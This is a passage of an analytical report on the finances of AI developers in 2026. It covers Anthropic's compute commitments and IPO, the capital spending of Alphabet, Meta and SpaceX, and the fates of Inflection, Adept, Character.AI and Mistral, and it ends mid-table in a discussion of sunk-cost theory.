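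The conditions can also hurt Anthropic. Many of its suppliers must borrow to build, using Anthropic's promise to pay to secure the loans. By the end of June, Anthropic had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started, according to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026). If lenders lose confidence in AI, some of this capacity will arrive late or never, and Anthropic will have to keep buying compute at short notice.

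Google, Amazon and Microsoft also invest in Anthropic, pay to use its models and compete with it. Anthropic warns in the prospectus that they could put their own computing needs first and could learn about its business from its orders.

### Customers who can leave

Anthropic has committed to pay its suppliers far more than its customers have committed to pay it. About 79% of its revenue in the first nine months of the year came from customers who pay by use, many of whom can cut back or leave with little or no notice. At the end of September, it had $13.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, which is less than three months of sales at the third-quarter rate and a fifth of its compute commitments for the following year.

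The way Anthropic has grown adds to the risk. Existing customers spend about nine times what they spent a year ago (a net revenue retention of about 900%), and most have no contract requiring them to keep spending that much. The five largest customers brought in about a quarter of revenue over nine months. Some customers also compete with Anthropic. Spellbook, which makes contract-review software, moved much of its spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched its own legal product.

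On the other hand, Anthropic has many customers. More than 11,900 of them each spent at least $100,000 over the past year, and about 40 million smaller ones supplied 26% of revenue. Many customers would probably leave suddenly only if something affected them all, such as a much better or cheaper rival model or a recession. To reduce this risk, Anthropic offers discounts to businesses that sign multi-year contracts with a minimum spend.

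### A 20% fall in revenue

The table below shows how a 20% fall in revenue would affect Anthropic if it couldn't reduce its compute bill. It assumes that other costs stay at their third-quarter level of about $18.2 billion a year, excluding share-based pay and donations. The first two columns use third-quarter revenue and compute, multiplied by four. The last two use October's run-rate revenue and the compute commitments for the twelve months from October 2026.

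| Billions of dollars a year | Third-quarter pace | Revenue 20% lower | Next year's compute, October revenue | Revenue 20% lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 67.8 | 54.3 | 81.0 | 64.8 |
| Compute | 39.5 | 39.5 | 70.7 | 70.7 |
| Other costs | 18.2 | 18.2 | 18.2 | 18.2 |
| Left over | 10.1 | –3.4 | –7.9 | –24.1 |

At the third-quarter pace, the fall in revenue turns a comfortable surplus into a small deficit. With next year's compute, Anthropic runs a deficit even if revenue just stops growing, and a 20% fall in revenue triples that deficit. These figures are approximate because Anthropic doesn't always make a contract payment in the same year that it records the expense.

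Anthropic could afford any of these outcomes for a while. It had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, enough to cover the gap in the worst column for more than five years. But several years without growth would be much harder to survive than one bad year, because the commitments keep rising. At $117 billion of compute a year, the same revenue of $64.8 billion would leave a gap of about $70 billion.

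The reason revenue falls also matters. If customers use Claude less, Anthropic can use the spare machines for research. But if a rival forces it to cut prices, Anthropic still needs its machines to serve the same customers for less money.

At a conference in December 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, discussed the danger of reserving too much compute. He said that Anthropic plans around a growth forecast near the 10th percentile, which it expects to beat nine times out of ten. Outsiders can't check whether the commitments still follow that rule, because Anthropic hasn't published the forecast. If the commitments do follow it, Anthropic's pessimistic case must still include very large growth by 2028.

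Fixed bills also make it expensive to delay a release. Next year's commitments average almost $1.4 billion a week, which Anthropic must pay whether or not it has a new model to sell. Its cash would cover a delay of some months if customers stayed, but keeping them may be harder than paying the bills. Mowshowitz interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic would slow down only if the rest of the industry did too.

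### The slower third quarter

Anthropic's revenue grew 144% in the second quarter and 47% in the third. Growth rates usually fall as a company gets bigger, but the dollar increase shrank too, from $6.8 billion to $5.4 billion. In *Anthropic's growth just flattened (really)*, published in October before the full figures were available, Henry Blodget estimated from press reports that monthly revenue barely grew between July and September. The later figures support his estimate, since run-rate revenue was about $65 billion at the end of July and averaged $67.8 billion over the whole quarter.

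Mowshowitz mostly blames the models. He writes that users disliked three successive versions of Claude Opus and were impressed by OpenAI's Astra. Figures on coding tools are consistent with this. In the four weeks to 10 August, use of OpenAI's Codex grew by 20.8% and use of Anthropic's Claude Code grew by 5.2%, according to Huxiu's *OpenAI Codex活跃用户破2000万，Claude Code增速放缓* (2026).

The timing is a problem for part of this account, because Astra was still in development on 22 August and could have affected only the last weeks of the quarter. The coding figures measure users rather than revenue, and many of the developers who were easiest to attract were already using Claude Code.

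OpenAI's revenue rose from $6.7 billion in the second quarter to about $10 billion in the third, growing about as fast as Anthropic's. Anthropic had 63% of their combined revenue in both quarters. The two companies count cloud sales differently, so the exact share is uncertain, but the lack of change is still informative. Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI in the second quarter, but its share did not rise further in the third. This is consistent with Anthropic losing an advantage in model quality, but not with customers leaving for OpenAI in large numbers.

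Weaker demand for AI in general is the first of at least three other possible causes. In payment data from more than 85,000 American businesses, spending by the 1% who spend most on AI peaked in July, according to SaaStr's *The Top 1% of AI Spenders Stalled in Q3* (2026). If those businesses had only switched suppliers, their total spending would not necessarily have stalled. OpenAI's strong quarter suggests that any pause was limited to some kinds of customer.

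Price cuts are another possible cause of the slowdown. *Anthropic缓存降价拖累增速 企业份额反超OpenAI* (CFi.CN, 2026) summarises broker research that attributes most of the slowdown to them. From September, Anthropic charged 20% less for ordinary use and 60% less for rereading text it had already stored. The brokers estimate the lost sales at nearly $40 billion a year, which would be more than $3 billion in September alone. Anthropic puts the loss for the whole third quarter at $600 million, including discounts in contracts. Adding that back raises growth only from 47% to 52%, so the cuts can't have been the main cause of the slowdown that quarter, although they probably cost Anthropic much more in the fourth.

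Anthropic may also have had too little compute to sell more. Its large purchases of expensive compute suggest that demand exceeded its long-term capacity, and the same brokers concluded from slower response times in November that it was near full capacity. This explanation is hard to reconcile with the $5.0 billion of extra compute it obtained, unless much of that arrived late in the quarter or went to research.

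Growth picked up again in October. Run-rate revenue at the end of the month was 19% above the third-quarter average, and the brokers found that daily use was 50% to 80% higher. On OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can easily switch between models, Anthropic's share rose from 13.3% to 34.8%. This looks like strong evidence that customers respond to a better offer, but it is impossible to tell from these figures whether better quality or lower prices brought them back, because Anthropic introduced some of its price cuts with new versions of its models.

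Weaker models probably explain part of the slow quarter, though the evidence doesn't show how much.

### Where the share offering stands

Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each on 18 November, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). A day earlier, it had planned to offer 825 million shares at $70 to $78, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). It then increased the offering to 980 million shares. Anthropic sold 956 million of these itself, for about $79 billion before fees, and existing shareholders sold the rest (Anthropic, 2026). A separate placement of $26 billion brings the total to about $105 billion. The banks that managed the sale have 30 days to buy up to 147 million more shares, which would add as much as $12 billion.

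The shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November. They closed that day at just over $97, 17% above the offer price, although US share indexes were at seven-month lows, according to Stan's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026). On 4 December they closed at $91.88, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's ANT Falls More Than 2% in Dec. 7 Overnight Trading* (2026).

The new money and what Anthropic held at the end of September come to about $237 billion. That would cover its committed compute spending until early 2029 if it had no revenue and no other costs.

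The new shareholders will have little direct say over how fast Anthropic releases models. A single share that the founders hold through a joint company carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic elects most of the board. Investors can still sell their shares, and a lower share price would make it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money and to pay its staff in shares.

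## Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX: compute paid for by other businesses

OpenAI and Anthropic depend on customers and investors to pay for their compute. Three of their competitors can also draw on income from other businesses within the same company. Google DeepMind, which develops the Gemini models, is part of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Alphabet makes most of its profit from advertising. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram and develops the Muse models, also relies on advertising for its income. xAI, which develops the Grok models, belongs to SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite internet company.

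These companies build most of their own data centres, so much of their compute bill appears as capital expenditure. Alphabet plans to spend $195 billion to $205 billion in 2026 (Rijo, *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*, 2026). Meta has raised the low end of its range to $135 billion (EconoTimes, *Meta Posts 26% Ad Growth*, 2026). SpaceX did not publish a forecast with its latest results, but analysts expected about $70 billion (Gerut, *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*, 2026).

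| | Alphabet | Meta | SpaceX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $127.6 billion | $64.6 billion | $14.6 billion |
| Capital expenditure, third quarter of 2026 | $51.4 billion | $34.9 billion | $19.6 billion |
| Capital expenditure as a share of revenue | 40% | 54% | 134% |
| Capital expenditure, all of 2026 | $195–205 billion | $135–145 billion | about $70 billion |

### Why Alphabet's profits no longer cover its spending

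Alphabet made an operating profit of $40.6 billion in the third quarter, 30% more than a year earlier. Its free cash flow (cash from operations minus capital expenditure) was minus $9.1 billion. It was already minus $5.9 billion in the second quarter, according to Gerut's *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (2026).

Alphabet's recent spending on property and equipment has barely reduced its profit so far. The company paid $51.4 billion for these assets in the quarter but booked only $8.4 billion of depreciation, the part of past spending that counts as a cost in that quarter. Depreciation will rise as new equipment comes into use, and it will keep reducing profits for years even if Alphabet stops building.

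A year earlier, Alphabet's free cash flow was positive, at $24.5 billion. It has since fallen by $33.5 billion, of which $27.4 billion is due to higher capital expenditure. The other $6.1 billion is due to a fall in operating cash flow, from $48.4 billion to $42.3 billion.

Part of that weakness may be temporary, because about $17.4 billion of cash went into items such as unpaid customer bills, taxes and unsold stock. Alphabet's inventory grew from $2.4 billion at the end of 2025 to $13.3 billion at the end of September. The company gives no reason, but it has begun to sell complete systems built around TPUs, its own AI chips, so it may be holding hardware for customers. Without the $17.4 billion outflow, free cash flow would have been about $8 billion positive. It would not have stayed positive, because Alphabet has to spend another $63 billion to $73 billion in the fourth quarter to meet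 its plan, and its operations generated less than $60 billion in the third quarter even with the $17.4 billion added back.

Alphabet has turned to investors for the difference. In June it announced that it had raised $84.8 billion by selling shares, including $10 billion from Berkshire Hathaway. In the third quarter it sold $28.7 billion of bonds and $12.4 billion of shares, and bought back no stock. The $12.4 billion may be part of the sale announced in June, so adding the two figures could count the same money twice.

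The gap will probably widen in 2027. Gerut reports that capital expenditure should reach $300 billion that year, and Alphabet's operations generated about $180 billion over the past twelve months. If that figure doesn't grow, Alphabet will have to find another $120 billion, more than Anthropic raised from its share offering and private placement together. If it grows by 13%, as it did in the first nine months of 2026, Alphabet will still be almost $100 billion short.

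### Models, cloud customers and advertising

Alphabet doesn't publish how it divides its compute between Gemini, cloud customers and advertising, but cloud customers clearly account for a large part. Google Cloud's revenue doubled in a year to $30.7 billion in the third quarter. Alphabet also has $567.7 billion of contracted revenue still to come, according to Rijo's *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (2026). Anthropic has promised Google $121.3 billion, equal to about a fifth of that sum.

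Some of Alphabet's capital expenditure therefore buys machines that Anthropic, a direct competitor of Google DeepMind, will pay to use. This makes it misleading to compare Alphabet's $205 billion with the roughly $29 billion that Anthropic may spend on compute in 2026. Much of the $205 billion is unrelated to Gemini, and the comparison would count some machines twice, once when Google buys them and again when Anthropic rents them.

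Alphabet's profit figures give a rough idea of what it spends on developing models. In the third quarter, Google Services, which includes Search and YouTube, made an operating profit of $39.2 billion, and Google Cloud made about $11.1 billion, or 36.2% of its revenue. Together they earned $9.7 billion more than Alphabet as a whole. The difference is the cost of Alphabet's smaller ventures and its central expenses, which since 2023 have included developing its general AI models, so central spending on model development was probably below $9.7 billion for the quarter. Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on compute alone, but that also covered serving customers, while Alphabet records most of the cost of running Gemini for users outside its central expenses.

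Meta's position is simpler, because advertising brought in $63.1 billion of its $64.6 billion revenue. It has no cloud business near Google's scale, so its compute mostly serves its own apps, advertising and models. Meta doesn't publish how its compute is split among these uses either.

AI can earn money for Meta without anyone paying for a model. Meta uses AI to recommend posts and place advertisements, and in the third quarter it showed 10% more advertisements than a year earlier at prices 14% higher. Advertising revenue grew by about $13 billion. If better AI caused even a quarter of that growth, it brought in more than $3 billion in three months. But the systems that choose posts and advertisements are largely separate from general models such as Muse, so this is weak evidence that Muse is paying for itself. There is more direct evidence in EconoTimes' *Meta Reports Offline AI Gains*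 (2026), which reports that Muse models lowered the cost of processing content in tests Meta ran outside its live services.

Meta's free cash flow fell to minus $2.1 billion in the third quarter. Capital expenditure had nearly doubled in a year, as Gerut (2026) reported in *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*, and operations generated only about $32.8 billion. Meta also recorded a $9.9 billion charge for settling lawsuits with US states over the protection of young users, according to 정's *메타 3분기 매출 26% 늘었지만⋯소송 비용에 순익 부진* (2026). Without the charge, earnings would have been $7.40 a share instead of $3.83. If Meta paid the settlement within the quarter, that payment alone explains the negative cash flow. If not, the payment will reduce cash flow in a later quarter.

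Meta's free cash flow was negative $2.12 billion, but the company said in a document for shareholders that it may need to raise hundreds of billions of dollars over several years, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Reports Negative $2.12 Billion Free Cash Flow as AI Spending Rises* (2026).

### How SpaceX came to own xAI

xAI released its first Grok model in November 2023. In March 2025 it bought X, the social network formerly called Twitter, and in February 2026 SpaceX bought xAI. Musk controlled all three companies, so SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a version of the prospectus for its stock market listing, treats them as one business in earlier years too. Its AI unit includes both xAI and X.

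| Billions of dollars | AI unit, 2025 | Satellite internet, 2025 | AI unit, first quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 3.2 | 11.4 | 0.8 |
| Operating result | –6.4 | +4.4 | –2.5 |
| Capital expenditure | 12.7 | 4.2 | 7.7 |

Grok's sales must have been small. The AI unit's first-quarter revenue of $818 million was about a third less than Twitter alone earned in the quarter before Musk took it over, according to Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026). Some of that $818 million also came from X's advertising and subscriptions.

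Morningstar's *6 Charts on SpaceX’s Pre-IPO Financials* describes Starlink, the satellite internet service, as effectively subsidising xAI. It did, but it could have supplied only about a fifth of the roughly $14 billion the AI unit needed in 2025. Before depreciation, share-based pay and some other items, the satellite business earned $7.2 billion that year. It spent $4.2 billion on its own equipment, which left $3.0 billion. On the same measure, the AI unit lost $1.2 billion, and it spent another $12.7 billion on equipment.

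In 2025, xAI resembled OpenAI more than Google DeepMind, because most of its compute money had to come from investors and lenders. SpaceX listed its shares in June 2026, but analysts still expect it to borrow heavily, with its debt rising from $50.7 billion in 2025 to $350 billion in 2029.

### Renting Colossus to a competitor

xAI built two very large data centres, Colossus and Colossus II, with about one gigawatt of computing power between them. It opened the first part of Colossus in 122 days by converting an existing factory. In May 2026 SpaceX agreed to rent Anthropic about 325,000 Nvidia chips across the two sites. Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a lower fee in May and June while the capacity came online. After the first three months, either side could end the deal with 90 days' notice.

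Over its full term the contract was worth nearly $45 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). Epoch AI estimates that building and equipping a typical one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion. On that estimate, three years of rent would pay for both sites and leave SpaceX with the rest of their capacity for its own use. But the rent could stop after 90 days, so SpaceX could not count on receiving all three years of it, and lenders would have reason to give it little weight.

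SpaceX wanted the short notice period. In a post quoted in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic and SpaceX* (2026), Musk wrote, "The short term was our request, not Anthropic's." SpaceX explained in the prospectus that it could earn money from part of its capacity and still take the machines back for its own projects. It added that it had enough compute for its own models and was training Grok-5 at Colossus II.

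SpaceX may have built faster than its researchers could use the machines. It could have kept the chips and run more experiments, as other developers do with spare capacity, but the rental income was hard to refuse. At $1.25 billion a month, Anthropic would pay $3.75 billion a quarter, more than four times what SpaceX's whole AI unit had earned in the first three months of the year. Anthropic could afford the rent because it had customers waiting. SpaceX would have needed either a much more popular Grok or a strong belief in the value of extra research to justify turning the money down.

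A developer with a commercial lead can therefore get compute from a competitor that has spent years building it. Anthropic could use its sales to outbid xAI's own researchers for machines that xAI already had, without owning data centres or waiting for new ones. This weakens the idea that whoever owns the most compute will end up with the best models.

However, renting to a competitor isn't always a sign of weak demand. Google rents capacity to Anthropic while offering one of the best models, and as an investor in Anthropic it gains when Anthropic grows. Google is also short of compute. In June it agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month for capacity, and a Google Cloud spokesperson said the deal would help it meet demand, according to The Straits Times' *SpaceX inks $38.7 billion computing power deal with Google* (2026). The contract covers about 110,000 Nvidia chips from October 2026 to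 June 2029, according to Tech Times' *Google Will Pay SpaceX $920 Million A Month For Nvidia GPU Capacity* (2026).

Google is paying about $8,400 per chip each month, while Anthropic's original price was about $3,800. The difference suggests how much a large, wealthy buyer will pay when it needs capacity soon. It doesn't prove that Google got a bad deal, because the chips may be of different generations.

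Anthropic and SpaceX have since expanded their arrangement to as much as $84.5 billion, according to IT之家's *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议* (2026), which draws on Reuters. Once SpaceX delivers everything, Anthropic will pay about $3.1 billion a month under two agreements, or $37 billion a year, which is nearly as much as its entire compute bill at its third-quarter pace. From January 2027, either side can give 90 days' notice to end one agreement, and from March the other, so the supply could begin to shrink by early April.

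Cape Fear Advisors points out that this could happen before Anthropic's replacement capacity arrives. SpaceX, a competitor, could then force Anthropic to limit customers' use or take machines away from research, which might delay its next model. But SpaceX would lose a lot of revenue by doing so. The AI unit's revenue rose from $2.6 billion in the second quarter to $7.6 billion in the third, and about $5.0 billion of that came from Anthropic. The rent also helped SpaceX make its first operating profit as a public company, $2.8 billion. Without the rent, and with the same costs, it would have made a loss.

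SpaceX's capital expenditure on AI was $16.4 billion in the third quarter, still more than twice the AI unit's revenue, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026). The analyst Craig Moffett argues that spending on this scale needs customers outside the technology industry. SpaceX's main tenant, Anthropic, is itself a technology company, and can pay its rent only as long as money keeps coming in from its own customers or investors.

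### Whether the money bought a lead

At the end of 2026, the strongest publicly available models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Neither Meta nor xAI has a model in that group, although Meta's capital expenditure for the year is several times what Anthropic probably spent on compute.

AI revenue is harder to compare because only Anthropic and OpenAI earn nearly all of their revenue from models. Even at the upper limits below, Meta and SpaceX are far behind.

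| Third quarter of 2026 | Revenue from AI models |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | $17.0 billion |
| OpenAI | about $10 billion |
| Alphabet | Unknown; part of Google Cloud's $30.7 billion and of other businesses |
| SpaceX | At most about $2.6 billion, including X's advertising |
| Meta | At most about $1.5 billion in direct sales |

The SpaceX figure excludes rent from Anthropic but includes sales from Cursor, a maker of programming tools that SpaceX acquired. The Meta figure is everything the company earned outside advertising, including from products that have little to do with Muse.

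Money quickly brought xAI close to the leading developers. SpaceX says Grok matched leading models within two years of its first release on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult, expert-written science questions. This is only one test, chosen by the company selling the shares, but few new developers could have reached even that result without a parent company or founder willing to pay for the computers. xAI has found it harder to stay among the leaders and to find paying customers.

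Any of several advantages could explain why Alphabet has done better than Meta. Before the current rise in spending, Google already had its own AI chips, a long history of AI research and products with enormous numbers of users. Capital expenditure is also a poor measure of effort on models, since all three companies use data centres for other things. The comparison does show that spending tens of billions of dollars a year is not enough by itself to succeed.

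A wealthy parent company can keep paying while its AI developer catches up. Meta can pay for several disappointing generations of models out of advertising revenue, whereas OpenAI would struggle to raise money if its models fell well behind. In principle, this should also let Meta's AI researchers wait until a model is ready. But the parent's main business can also create pressure to release early. Google, for example, hurried out a chatbot in 2023 because it feared for Search, the business that pays for its models and that AI may damage.

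### Investors' patience in autumn 2026

Investors raised the same fear when Alphabet reported third-quarter results on 28 October. Search revenue grew 12%, below the 15% analysts had expected and down from 19% growth in the first quarter and 17% in the second. David Wagner, a fund manager at Aptus Capital Advisors, wrote that Google Cloud had done its job and that "the problem is everything else", and described a fear that AI would eat into Search.

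Other investors objected to the way Alphabet pays for its data centres. The technology analyst Luke Lango wrote that the company was now using its shareholders' money instead of its own cash. He thought demand for AI was strong and the market was worried about funding. Alphabet's shares fell 12.64% the next day, according to EconoTimes' *Alphabet Shares Fall 12.64% as Quarterly Spending Tops Cash Flow* (2026). Estimates during the day put the loss in market value at $480 billion to $511 billion, more than twice what Alphabet plans to invest in 2026.

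Negative free cash flow was probably not Alphabet's whole problem. A week earlier, Meta had also reported negative free cash flow and raised the low end of its spending plan, yet its shares rose about 6.7% in after-hours trading. The most obvious difference is that Meta's advertising revenue grew 26%, more than twice as fast as Google Search revenue. Alphabet also had a larger deficit and had sold new shares, and investors may have grown more nervous about AI in the week between the reports. Still, investors seem to tolerate heavy spending more when the business that pays for it is growing quickly.

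To raise another $84.8 billion, Alphabet would have had to issue about 261 million shares before its share price fell, and 299 million at the closing price on 29 October. Alphabet can bear that, because it was still worth well over $3 trillion and the new shares would have been only 2% or 3% of the company. SpaceX depends more on outside money, so a long fall in AI shares would hurt it sooner. Its investors have little influence beyond providing or withholding that money, because Musk holds enough votes to decide most shareholder matters.

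Neither Alphabet nor Meta cut its spending plans when it reported results, and Alphabet confirmed its forecast for 2026. But both reported before the worst of the fall in share prices, which took US indexes to seven-month lows by 19 November. Their plans for 2027 will be a better test of whether investors can slow the spending. Anthropic still raised about $105 billion in November, while OpenAI was struggling to complete a much smaller round.

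Alphabet would also find it hard to cut spending quickly. It has signed $924.4 billion of purchase commitments for chips, servers, electricity and video rights, and another $130.5 billion of leases for data centres and energy that have yet to start. It has also given $98.5 billion of guarantees and similar support for other companies' data centres and power equipment, and may have to pay if the tenants don't. Some of this support is for data centres that will house Anthropic's machines. If Anthropic ran out of money, Alphabet could lose a large cloud customer and have to cover part of that customer's rent.

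## Inflection, Adept, Character.AI and Mistral: developers with smaller budgets

Inflection, Adept, Character.AI and Mistral set out to train their own models without a wealthy parent company to pay for compute, and with far less money than OpenAI or Google. In 2024, Microsoft, Amazon and Google hired the leaders of the first three and paid to license their technology, while Mistral has stayed independent.

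| Developer | Raised from investors | Deal in 2024 | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection | About $1.5 billion | Microsoft hired almost all staff and paid $650 million | Turned to business customers |
| Adept | About $415 million | Amazon hired most staff and paid about $330 million | Gave up its plan to build general models |
| Character.AI | At least $150 million | Google hired the founders and paid about $2.7 billion | Bankrupt in October 2026 |
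| Mistral | Nearly €6 billion | None | Still trains its own models |

### Inflection and Adept

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, started Inflection in March 2022 with the researcher Karén Simonyan and the investor Reid Hoffman. Its main product was Pi, a free chatbot meant to be a sympathetic companion. In June 2023 Inflection raised $1.3 billion from Microsoft, Nvidia and others, and planned a cluster of 22,000 Nvidia H100 chips. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip per hour, the cluster would cost about $385 million a year. The $1.3 billion would have covered a little over three years of that, with nothing left for staff or the larger clusters that later models would need.

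Nine months later, Microsoft hired Suleyman, Simonyan and almost all of their colleagues. It also paid $650 million to license Inflection's technology, which gave Inflection's investors their return, according to GZERO Media's *Microsoft's Inflection deal gets a closer look*. The payment was about a sixth of Inflection's $4 billion valuation.

*Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024), a ruling by the UK's Competition and Markets Authority, contains the best evidence on why Inflection gave up. Inflection's models scored close to leading ones on common tests, and cost less to train and run than some of them. But its chatbot, Pi, ranked tenth of 14 chatbots in UK web visits, and its share of visits barely changed in early 2024 while many rivals grew. Microsoft told the regulator that subscriptions were unlikely to pay for new models because Pi had so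 few users.

Microsoft had a reason to describe Inflection as weak, because it wanted the deal approved, but Inflection's other competitors described it similarly to the CMA, and several didn't know its products well enough to judge them. Inflection therefore seems to have been short of money because it had too few customers. Cheaper compute would have given it more time, but it would still have needed a way to earn money from Pi.

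Funding was more clearly the problem at Adept. Founded in 2022, the company trained its own models to build AI agents that could operate ordinary office software. It raised $65 million in its first year and $350 million in March 2023. When Amazon hired its chief executive, David Luan, and most of his team in June 2024, Adept said its original plan would have required it to spend much of its attention raising money for models. In total, Adept had raised less than a tenth of the $5 billion that OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024.

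Adept had also sold little by then, so investors may have doubted the product as well as the cost of the models. These doubts are hard to separate for an agent company, because its agents can only be as reliable as the models behind them. Developers with larger budgets were also adding the same abilities to their own models.

### Character.AI's two failures

Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas left Google in 2021 to found Character.AI, whose users chat with invented characters. In 2023 it raised $150 million at a $1 billion valuation. In August 2024 Google hired both founders back, along with some of their researchers, and reportedly paid $2.7 billion for a licence. Much of that money went to shareholders. Character.AI kept its app but stopped training large models from scratch and built on other developers' models instead.

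This removed one of the largest costs of competing with OpenAI, yet the company filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. It told the court that high costs, possible legal liabilities and dealings with regulators had left it unable to generate enough cash, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). It had more than $50 million in debt (Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*).

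Families sued Character.AI after teenagers who had used its chatbots harmed themselves or died by suicide, and its chief executive blamed the bankruptcy on "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds" (CBS News, *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*). But the company also described the business in its filings as unsustainable even without the legal costs (Koebler 2026, *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*). Character.AI had tried to save money by making its product worse, but this failed.

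A company facing lawsuits has some reason to play down their role. Besides adding legal fees, the lawsuits may have contributed to Character.AI's decision in late 2025 to stop under-18s from holding open-ended conversations with its characters, which must have driven away some of its keenest users. Even so, inference was a separate problem, because companion apps attract people who chat for hours, and every message uses compute, whether or not the user pays.

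Koebler's title overstates the case, since Anthropic covers its compute bill from sales. The bankruptcy is poor evidence about the cost of training leading models, because Character.AI had stopped training them two years earlier. The bankruptcy does show that a popular app can fail because of the cost of running models if too few of its users pay.

The winning bid at auction for the app, brand and models was just over $32 million, and Disney agreed to pay another $20 million for a licence and certain legal claims, according to Character.AI's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Only $24.7 million of the winning bid was cash, and both sales needed approval at a court hearing on 7 and 8 December (Faisal 2026, *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction*). The buyer gets 21 million user accounts, according to The News International's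 *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026), so the winning bid was about $1.50 per account. Two years earlier, Google had paid more than 80 times the winning bid for the founders and a licence.

### What competition authorities decided

Merger law usually covers one company buying another. In these three deals, the buyers hired people and licensed technology from the smaller companies, which continued to exist, so authorities first had to decide whether they could review such deals.

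The CMA found that Microsoft had in effect taken over part of a business, because the knowledge of the team it hired, combined with the licence, let Microsoft continue Inflection's plans. Microsoft had argued that it had not taken over Pi, its users or their data. The CMA added that hiring a team could count as a merger even without other assets.

It then cleared the deal. Because of Microsoft's influence over OpenAI, the regulator counted ChatGPT as a Microsoft product, which gave Microsoft and Inflection a combined 60% to 70% of UK visits to the 14 chatbots. Inflection's Pi contributed less than five percentage points of this. The figures are rough, since Microsoft chose the 14 chatbots and the data left out visits through phone apps. The regulator also thought Inflection would probably not have become a stronger competitor later, because rivals could easily copy any feature that proved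 popular.

The ruling protects small developers less than it seems to. A developer that sells because it has run out of money or customers will usually be a weak competitor by then, so regulators will find that the deal removes little competition. Blocking the deal might not save the developer either. But regulators reviewing one deal can't easily account for a pattern, and Microsoft, Amazon and Google made these three deals within five months.

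Inquiries by other authorities made less progress, and none stopped the staff from moving. The European Commission also regarded the Inflection deal as a merger, but dropped the matter in September 2024 when national authorities withdrew their requests for a review. Germany's competition authority agreed that it was a merger but found that Inflection did too little business in Germany for a review. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission looked into the Microsoft and Amazon deals, and the Justice Department looked into Google's.

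### Mistral

Three French researchers who had worked at Google DeepMind and Meta founded Mistral in Paris in April 2023. Many of its models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them, and it sells services around them. In September 2026 it raised €3 billion at a valuation of more than €21 billion, partly to buy compute for training (Mistral's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*). Samsung led the round. The European Commission's Scaleup Europe Fund was one of the co-leaders, according to Stanciuc's *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation* (2026).

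That is a lot of money for a European technology company, but it would pay for roughly a month of compute at Anthropic's third-quarter pace. Mistral's run-rate revenue was a little over $400 million in February 2026, and its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, hoped to pass $1 billion by the end of the year. Anthropic's run-rate revenue was about $81 billion in October.

Mistral has also begun to build its own computing capacity. In early 2026 it announced a €1.2 billion data centre project in Sweden and borrowed $830 million to equip a site near Paris with 13,800 Nvidia chips. The Paris site has fewer chips than Inflection planned in 2023, though each of Mistral's is several times as powerful. SpaceX rents Anthropic more than 15 times as many chips as the Paris site has, under their original agreement alone.

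With this budget, Mistral hasn't matched the strongest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. It competes by letting customers such as banks and ministries run its models on their own machines, keep their data in-house and avoid depending on an American or Chinese supplier. Mistral counts more than 125 large companies as customers, including Airbus and HSBC. It also describes itself as the only company to offer open-weight models, the computing capacity to run them and finished products together, but Google and Alibaba do much the same.

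Mistral's survival shows that a developer can find customers without having the best model, but it is less clear that it could do so without political support. European governments want a supplier of their own, which helps Mistral win contracts and raise money. A similar company in California would have had a harder time.

### Why a bigger market may not have room for more developers

People often cite Inflection, Adept and Character.AI as evidence that AI will end up with a handful of developers. The economic argument for this prediction comes from John Sutton's book *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991).

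A sunk cost is money that a company can't get back if it leaves the market. Sutton called some of these costs exogenous because technology sets them. A salt producer, for example, needs a plant of a certain size, and a second plant wouldn't make its salt more attractive to buyers. Other sunk costs, usually advertising and research, are endogenous. The company chooses how much to spend on them, and spending more wins customers.

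When sunk costs are exogenous, a bigger market has room for more companies. When they are endogenous, the argument runs as follows:

1. The market grows, so each additional percentage point of market share is worth more.
2. Each leading company therefore has a reason to spend more on quality.
3. Its rivals must also spend more or lose customers.
4. The cost of competing rises along with the market, so newcomers find no more room than before.

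An invented example makes this concrete. Gross profit here means what is left of all companies' sales after the cost of serving customers. In one industry, each company has a fixed bill of $3 billion. In the other, each company chooses how much to spend on research, and one that spends twice as much as a rival earns 2.8 times as much gross profit. (Formally, its share of gross profit is proportional to its spending raised to the power 1.5.)

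| Gross profit in the whole market | Companies with a fixed bill | Companies that choose their spending |
|---|---|---|
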